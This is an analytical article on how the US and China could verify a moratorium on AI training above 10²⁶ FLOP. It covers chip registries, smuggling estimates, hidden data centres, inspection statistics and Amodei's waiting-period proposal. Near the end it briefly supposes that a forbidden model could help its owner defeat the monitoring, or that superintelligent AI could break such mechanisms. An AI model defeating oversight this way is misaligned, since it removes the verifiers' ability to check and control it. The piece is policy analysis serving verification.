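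If a chip without the mechanism sits in a known data centre, inspectors can still count it and measure its power use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues envisages monitoring chips remotely only once the technology is mature.

### Which old chips firmware could reach

Nvidia's H100 already has the main security features that signed pings and simple licences need, so a firmware update could probably add them to it and to later Nvidia chips. Together, these chips provide most of the computing power of Nvidia's existing chips. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Google and Huawei have also built or announced confidential computing for their AI chips, so updates might work on some of those. Older chips, such as Nvidia's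 A100, would probably need external devices.

A firmware update cannot make the hardware harder to tamper with, and it works only if the owner installs it. Chips already sold without a rule against out-of-date firmware will keep running without the update. Firmware can therefore help a verifier monitor declared chips, but not find hidden ones.

External devices can cover older chips. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might take one sensor or network tap per chip, which now means tens of millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less accurate. Replacing the chips would cost far more. Buying 50 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion, although newer chips provide more computing power for the money.

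### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have a strong incentive to keep their chips off a verifier's list. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, who was also charged, denies wrongdoing (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

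Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the case involved about 80,000 chips with the computing power of 141,000 H100s, enough for almost five forbidden runs. Not all of them necessarily reached China, but the indictment says that $510 million worth did and implies that most of the rest did too.

The case also shows that a printed serial number proves little. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and an accomplice using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, which they then put on dummy servers. A dummy server with a real sticker could not have signed a challenge with the missing chip's key.

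Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but that Nvidia had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Epoch AI considers the number that reached China very uncertain, and its range starts at zero. But 50,000 missing chips would be a serious problem for a verifier enforcing a moratorium, wherever they had gone.

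Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. Even 290,000 would be enough for ten forbidden training runs.

The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with publicly alleged diversions, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each sells. Their median results, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close. But the first calculation assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling. That figure is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it is not known whether chip smugglers are equally easy to catch.

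Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS estimated the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Both ranges overlap with Epoch AI's, so the estimates do not really contradict each other.

Many of these chips are probably in small groups. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time, so a cheat who relied on such sellers would need about a hundred orders to collect 29,000. A government could collect that many more easily than a company could. Beijing could also help a verifier. Reselling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so it could ask owners to register smuggled chips without having to prosecute them, although the owners might still fear American penalties.

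### Chips made in China

American export rules give the US little control over chips that Chinese companies design, make and sell in China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei recently passed Nvidia as China's largest supplier of AI computing power, measured by the chips' rated speeds. A pause in official Nvidia exports contributed to this.

Huawei's output is still small by world standards, but China can be far behind in total computing power and still have enough to break a moratorium. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that Chinese companies cannot make AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies restrict sales of the necessary equipment. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Colossus 2 is more powerful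 than an earlier record holder, which had the power of about 700,000 H100s, so Horinger has the power of at least roughly 49,000 H100s, more than the forbidden run needs.

Outsiders also know less about China's chips. A Federal Reserve note (2026) treats public figures for Chinese AI systems as lower bounds because information about the country's computing infrastructure is so limited.

Only the Chinese government could make Huawei add a mechanism to its chips, so these chips can be covered only if China joins the moratorium. If it did, covering them might be no harder than covering Nvidia's, because Huawei has already worked on confidential computing and few factories make advanced chips. American inspectors would want the same access to the Chinese factories that Chinese inspectors would want to TSMC's.

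Waiting could make it harder to cover enough chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development. If this is happening in China, the export controls that now limit its chip stock are also increasing the share of future chips that only Beijing can regulate.

### A registry from factory to data centre

A registry lets a verifier follow chips that cannot report for themselves. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips, so new chips are easiest to count there. Combining their proposals with those of Baker and colleagues gives roughly this procedure:

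1. Governments register every factory that can make advanced chips. Inspectors check how many chips it could produce and how many it does.
2. The maker gives each chip an identity that is hard to copy, preferably a private key, and enters it in the registry.
3. Each company that packages the chip, builds it into a server or ships it records what it received and what it passed on. If the two records of a transfer disagree, inspectors investigate.
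4. The data centre confirms that the chip has arrived. Inspectors check a random sample, while cameras and monitored exits make it harder to take chips away.
5. The owner reports any sale or move. A chip leaves the registry only after the verifier has confirmed its destruction.

The verifier can then subtract the number of chips it can locate from the number the factories made. The same calculation revealed the gap at Megaspeed.

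A factory could defeat the count at the start by reporting good chips as defective. If it made a million good chips a year and reported 3% of them as defective, it could hide 30,000. Inspectors would have to see the rejected chips and watch them being destroyed. Customs data offer another check, and Ansari cites research that used them to identify countries that controlled chips were passing through.

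The records would also have to be extremely accurate. With a stock of 50 million chips, losing track of one in 1,700 would leave enough missing for a forbidden training run. Honest mistakes could easily be that common, so a discrepancy would usually be a reason to send inspectors rather than proof of cheating.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a chip registry in less than a year. Registering existing chips would be harder, because no authority has tracked them centrally. The five largest owners are the obvious place to start. For small owners, Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives to move chips into large shared data centres, so that inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit. Owners could still use their chips over the internet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the readiness of this kind of centralisation as medium.

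### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Chips that never enter the registry still need electricity, cooling, a building and staff. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts (MW), as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 29,000 H100s would need about 35 MW. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size, but the customer could claim to run a factory or an ordinary data centre. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity, and AI accounts for less than a fifth of the power data centres use.

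A cheat could also divide the chips among six sites of about 6 MW each. Scher and Thiergart think a government could hide sites of this size, and that splitting a large run among 20 of them might add about 30% to its cost. Power use will become less revealing over time, because the amount of work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for three years, the whole run would need less than 9 MW.

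Satellite images have similar limits. They can show a large building under construction, with its power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show its heat. But neither is likely to show whether the computers inside are AI chips. Satellite images work best for very large sites. In September 2024 the largest known AI data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months since that August. A secret site with 29,000 H100s would be small beside today's largest. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for data centres might be effective if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

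Baker and colleagues would therefore use satellite images and public information, such as news reports and social media posts, to choose where to inspect. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could also analyse power grids. Inspectors need the right to visit a suspicious building at short notice, even if its owner says it contains no AI chips. They can also visit declared data centres during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities. An underwater site would be harder to spot from above, but few companies have experience of building one, and someone at those companies might reveal the project. Expertise in building underground is more common, but an underground site would probably still cost more and involve more people than an ordinary data centre.

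A secret training project's greatest weakness may be the number of people it needs. The paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. A secret project would also need people to obtain the chips and maintain the building. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively ready to use, because they need no new technology. A government could still choose a small, loyal staff and watch them closely, and it would need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research and engineering.

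## Checking a training moratorium from start to finish

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody in either country will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP for the next two years. Both governments want the agreement to work, but each suspects the other might cheat, so each verifies the other's chips. To keep the arithmetic simple, say the country under inspection has declared a million chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

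A hidden site would be the hardest violation to catch. If the country left 100,000 chips off its declaration, they could together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Unless the verifier finds the site before the run starts, it has less than a month to find it, confirm the violation and get the run stopped.

| Step | Best mechanism | Substitute if it is not ready | What might give a cheat away |
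|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Registry with a public key for each chip | Serial numbers, sales records and owners' lists | Factories made more chips than owners declared |
| Location | Signed pings | Inspectors, cameras and guarded exits | A late reply or a missing serial number |
| Records | Fingerprints of weights, checked against training records | Power sensors, after inspectors have read the code | Chip-time that no declared work explains |
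| Limits | Guarantee processors or expiring licences | Slow network links between small groups of chips | New cables, or traffic above the cap |
| Inspection | Short-notice visits to any building | Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Refused entry or conflicting accounts |
| Alarm | A second check by an unrelated method | Joint review by engineers from both countries | An explanation that fails the second check |
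| Response | Withholding licences | Cutting power, stopping chip sales, resuming training | Refusal to stop |

### Declaring and locating the chips

The two governments would begin by exchanging lists. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international body to oversee the system and keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres.

Scher and Thiergart mention the crude option of unplugging chips that nobody can check yet. A verifier could confirm that a site is off by checking its power supply and backup generators. They suggest this for emergencies and transitions, because it would also stop useful services. They also advise governments not to put AI data centres on sensitive military sites, because that would make verification much harder.

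The governments then have to decide which chips to leave out. Aarne and Petrie think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. Scher and Thiergart would exclude most of them too, but they are wary of exempting small data centres, because a government could combine many of them for one secret training run.

Signed pings would show that declared chips are in roughly the right area. Until a more precise method is ready, inspectors would check serial numbers, and cameras at jointly monitored exits would show whether anyone took chips away between visits. The START nuclear arms treaty provided for similar monitoring.

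Moving declared chips to a secret site would be a poor way to cheat. If 100,000 of a million declared chips were missing, inspectors who checked 29 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gone. Chinese inspectors in the United States would need about 1,100 checks to detect the same loss with the same confidence, because the country has roughly 36 million H100-equivalents. That is still manageable, so a careful cheat would use chips it had never declared.

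### Checking the work and limiting it

Trustworthy training records are years away, so the verifier would probably start with power sensors. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code briefly while the sensors record the chips' normal behaviour. Afterwards the verifier would need only the sensors, unless the readings changed or the operator introduced a new kind of work.

The inspectors would learn valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a while, with restricted contact with their own country. If AI is advancing quickly, those secrets could be out of date within months or a couple of years.

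A cheat could slow down training to make it look like inference. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%, so the disguise would double the length of a run on 100,000 chips from 29 days to 58. A government might accept the delay, but it would give the verifier another month to detect the run.

Honest records can also show less computation than the chips performed, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheat could claim to have repeated calculations but use the time for hidden work instead. Twenty such runs would hide 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier could test the claim by repeating part of a run, but only if both countries trust the data centre where this happens. Scher and Thiergart think building such a data centre might take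 years of collaboration.

Limiting how the chips are used may be easier than reading their records. Scher and Thiergart favour capping the connections between groups of about 128 chips. A group of 128 chips working alone would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Ordinary network equipment could impose the cap, and inspectors and cameras could check the cables without anyone seeing the code. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than a year.

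Groups that produce images or video would need more bandwidth, so Scher and Thiergart suggest giving them faster connections and watching them more closely.

Guarantee processors could apply the FLOP limit directly, but neither country would want to rely on a processor that the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie propose using two, one from each side. Both would check the same data, and the device would lock if their results differed. In their example, security costs rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Each country could also build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open.

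### When something looks wrong

Most alarms would probably be false. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any month that the other country is carrying out a secret training run, and that monitoring raises an alarm in 90% of months with a secret run and 5% of months without one. After an alarm, the chance of a real violation is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. That is a good reason to send inspectors, but not to abandon the agreement. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 77%.

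The second check must not fail for the same reasons as the first. Two classifiers that read the same power sensor would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas an interview with the site's engineers would not depend on the sensor.

The country might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make refusal itself a violation. The verifier would then not have to prove what was inside the building.

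The agreement should set deadlines for access. If an alarm comes ten days into a 29-day run and the governments argue about access for two weeks, inspectors arrive with five days left. If the country has to admit them within two days and they need three days to check the site, two weeks remain for a response.

### What the other country could do about it

Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their plan, so a government that detected a violation would have to find a response elsewhere. Withholding licences would stop only the chips that need them, and a hidden site would probably use chips that don't. The inspected country's own government could cut the power, which is the fastest remedy if a company has cheated without official approval but doesn't help if the government itself is responsible.

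An embargo would be slower. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. He argues that the chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item that nuclear suppliers restrict has between six and 59 manufacturers. The threat of an embargo could deter a country that needs foreign chips. It would be weaker against China, which makes its own, and an embargo would not affect the 100,000 chips already at the secret site.

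The other country could also resume its own training, which would limit how far it fell behind but end the moratorium. The two sides could agree beforehand on smaller penalties, such as a year of more intrusive inspections, so that the other country would have an option between doing nothing and ending the agreement.

The response gets much harder once the run is complete, because the cheat can copy the model's files to other sites. The verifier would then have to look for chips running the model, and Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring inference works only if the verifier can find every copy.

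### Where the verification plans differ

Scher and Thiergart build their plan around tracking chips, but would use inspectors wherever the technology isn't ready. They assume the cheater is one of the world's most capable governments and might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. If a moratorium had to start next year, their plan would be the most practical of the three, though it would require each country to admit the other's inspectors to very sensitive sites.

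Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared computing. For declared work, the verifier has to check that it happened as described and that the resulting models meet the rules. It also has to rule out undeclared work, both in known data centres and in hidden ones. They propose six layers of evidence:

- security features in the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
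- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

In this plan, each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the system still works if one layer fails. But the three technical layers are not yet reliable, so for now the plan would rely heavily on people being willing to talk.

Aarne and Petrie rely more on new hardware, and their guarantee processors could enforce rules as well as check compliance with them. They think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, starting with an imperfect interim standard, but that high assurance would take longer. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about combining verification with enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

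The plans also differ on how much hidden computing they allow. Baker and colleagues' plan covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would escape, and argue that this would not matter much for the most powerful models. Scher and Thiergart are less comfortable with exemptions and think even data centres with a few hundred chips might need monitoring.

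The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, which first appeared in November 2025, is close to Scher and Thiergart's plan, with inspections first and remote monitoring later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites it as one of two models for an international slowdown. He proposes that the United States pause its own AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious.

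### Is 10²⁶ FLOP the right limit?

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP helps verifiers because exceeding it takes so many chips, but it might not stop much training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

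Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10²⁶ FLOP had become the usual threshold for extra scrutiny and that governments intended to raise it over time. He thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for extra obligations at 10²⁵ FLOP, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that to 10²⁶. Kaplan's figures suggest that a moratorium would instead need a lower limit.

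The next table shows how a lower limit would affect detection. The third column uses Scher and Thiergart's estimate that 5,000 H100s need 6 MW. The last column gives the number of random checks inspectors would need for a 95% chance of discovering that the chips needed for a 100-day training run were missing from a declared stock of one million.

| Limit (FLOP) | Chips for a 100-day run | Power needed | Time on 100,000 hidden chips | Random checks |
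|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 35 MW | 29 days | 100 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3.5 MW | 2.9 days | 1,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 350 kW | 7 hours | 10,000 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 35 kW | 42 minutes | 98,000 |

A forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP is at the lower limit of what Baker and colleagues designed their plan to detect, and inspectors could still manage 1,000 checks. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only a few hundred chips, and 100,000 hidden chips could finish it before anyone saw the alarm, so the verifier would have to rely on finding the chips before the run started.

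The two countries would also need a procedure for lowering the limit as training methods improved. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, and the number of random checks would rise from about 100 to about 900.

A FLOP limit could still slow AI development. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which includes many experiments besides the final training run. A limit that counted only the largest run would miss those experiments. A limit on a developer's total research computing would cover them, but the verifier would have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers.

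### Training runs spread over distant sites

Splitting a run among several sites makes each site less conspicuous. A public example is INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on computers across three continents. According to the company's technical report, the model had 10 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The forbidden run is roughly 1,700 times as large.

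That comparison understates what a government could do. Prime Intellect combined many contributors' computers over the internet, but a government could build matching data centres and connect them with its own fibre. Google had already trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centres in 2023. It did not publish the run's size in FLOP, but the model was at the frontier at the time.

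A government with 100,000 undeclared chips could put 5,000 in each of 20 buildings. If splitting the run added 30% to the time, as Scher and Thiergart's cost estimate suggests it might, training would take 38 days instead of 29. The main danger for the government is detection, because the verifier could find any of 20 buildings. If the verifier had a 5% chance of finding each one, and the chances were independent, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. Splitting the run makes sense only if each small site is much harder to find than a single large one.

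One building would also be easier to explain away if inspectors found it, because its 5,000 chips could not have completed the forbidden run in 38 days on their own. Inspectors would have to trace the network connections or question the staff to show that the site was part of a larger operation.

### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, 2026, the head of Anthropic proposed a milder limit that the same tools might help to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law to slow development down. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Under his proposal, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models.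 A government agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.

Chips could check some parts of the waiting rule much better than others:

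| What the verifier needs to know | What chip records could show | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| When training ended | When the weights last changed | A definition of the end, since developers often keep fine-tuning |
| Whether the model is significantly more capable | Very little | Capability tests |
| Where the model is running | Which monitored chips hold its weights | Monitoring of every chip the company can use |
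| Whether its answers are training a successor | A link between the answers and the new run, if both carry receipts | A rule against training data without receipts |
| Whether researchers are using its ideas or code | Almost nothing | Access logs, staff interviews and outside evaluators |

The last row is the biggest problem. A new model might suggest a better training method in a few hundred words, and a researcher could then apply it using an older model. The chips would perform the same kind of inference for that researcher as for a customer with a programming question. Even heavy research use could be a small share of a company's computing. If it took up 1,000 of a million chips, inspectors would need about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those chips, and they would still have to work out what the chip was doing.

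A stricter rule, requiring the company to keep the new model's weights on a small group of declared chips during the wait, would be easier to check because evaluators could read every request. But it would also prevent the company from selling the model widely, whereas Amodei's proposal restricts only using the model to improve other models.

In his essay, Amodei also calls for every frontier company to admit outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. They would be better suited to this job than any chip, because they could read internal messages, ask researchers what they were working on and notice if a team was using the new model. Such access would be far more acceptable under an American law for American companies than under an agreement with China.

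The Chip Security Act would not help much either. Amodei supports it, but it covers only exported chips (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

On-chip checks would work much better for the delay in pretraining, because a large run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, but that delay may do less to slow AI down. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. By contrast, he expects a 60-to-90-day waiting period to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

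Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence, which they find the 14-day version would delay by 37 days. The effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Their estimate does not independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

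A company that secretly broke the rule might therefore gain only a few months. But Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even that gain would be tempting.

Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. This would suit chip-based checks better, because the verifier would measure computation instead of judging what a researcher had learned from a model. OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei. They want limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A verifier could not check those limits from records of a chip's operations without also testing the model itself.

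### Would likely detection be enough?

There is a strong case, based on the numbers above, that a moratorium is unenforceable. The 100,000 hidden chips are about 0.2% of the world's likely stock, and they need only a month to complete the secret run. A lower limit would shorten the run to days or hours, and the most reliable mechanisms will not be widespread for years. If the verifier raises an alarm, the cheater can call it a false one. If the secret run is worth 20 times the penalty for being caught, the verifier needs to catch more than 95% of attempts to make cheating unattractive.

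But the cheater has to stay hidden for much longer than 29 days, because it has to obtain the chips, build the site, recruit staff and run smaller experiments before the main run can start. Suppose the verifier has a 10% chance of discovering the project in any month. If the preparations take a year, the chance of discovery before the run begins is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. That would be enough to deter a government that expected the penalty to be at least 40% of the gain.

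Using several kinds of evidence helps in the same way. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers had a 20% chance of exposing a violation in time, and the layers were independent, together they would have a 74% chance. With only the three layers that depend on people, the chance would be 49%. The layers would not be fully independent, though, because a government that frightened its staff into silence would weaken both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

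Scher and Thiergart use a different standard. They want verification and enforcement to make violations many times harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. In the example, the cheat would have to be left with fewer than 1,000 usable chips instead of 100,000, so that the run took about eight years. They add that weaker measures could still be useful, especially in combination. This seems right, because a government deciding whether to cheat would consider the expense and delay as well as the chance of getting caught.

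A country that cheats may also need more than one successful training run. It would need chips to use the new model and more chips to develop the next one. Discovering the violation only after the first run would be bad for the other country, but it might still be early enough to prevent a lasting advantage. This argument fails if the first forbidden model is so capable that nobody can catch up, or if it can help its owner defeat the monitoring. Scher and Thiergart warn that mechanisms designed today are unlikely to withstand attacks by superintelligent AI.

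Reassuring a rival is harder than deterring a government from cheating. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 20% chance that China is cheating, and a year of monitoring finds nothing. The estimate should fall only to about 11% if the monitoring had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and to about 2% if it had a 90% chance. A 50% chance of detection might therefore deter a cautious government from cheating but still leave its rival too nervous to keep its own training on hold.

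Some critics think nobody will agree to stop. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a pause "literally impossible" and said there was no chance of a slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (June 2026). He was thinking partly of Elon Musk, who he said would never slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed training since then, so "no chance" was too strong, but both delays were voluntary and either company could end its own at any time.
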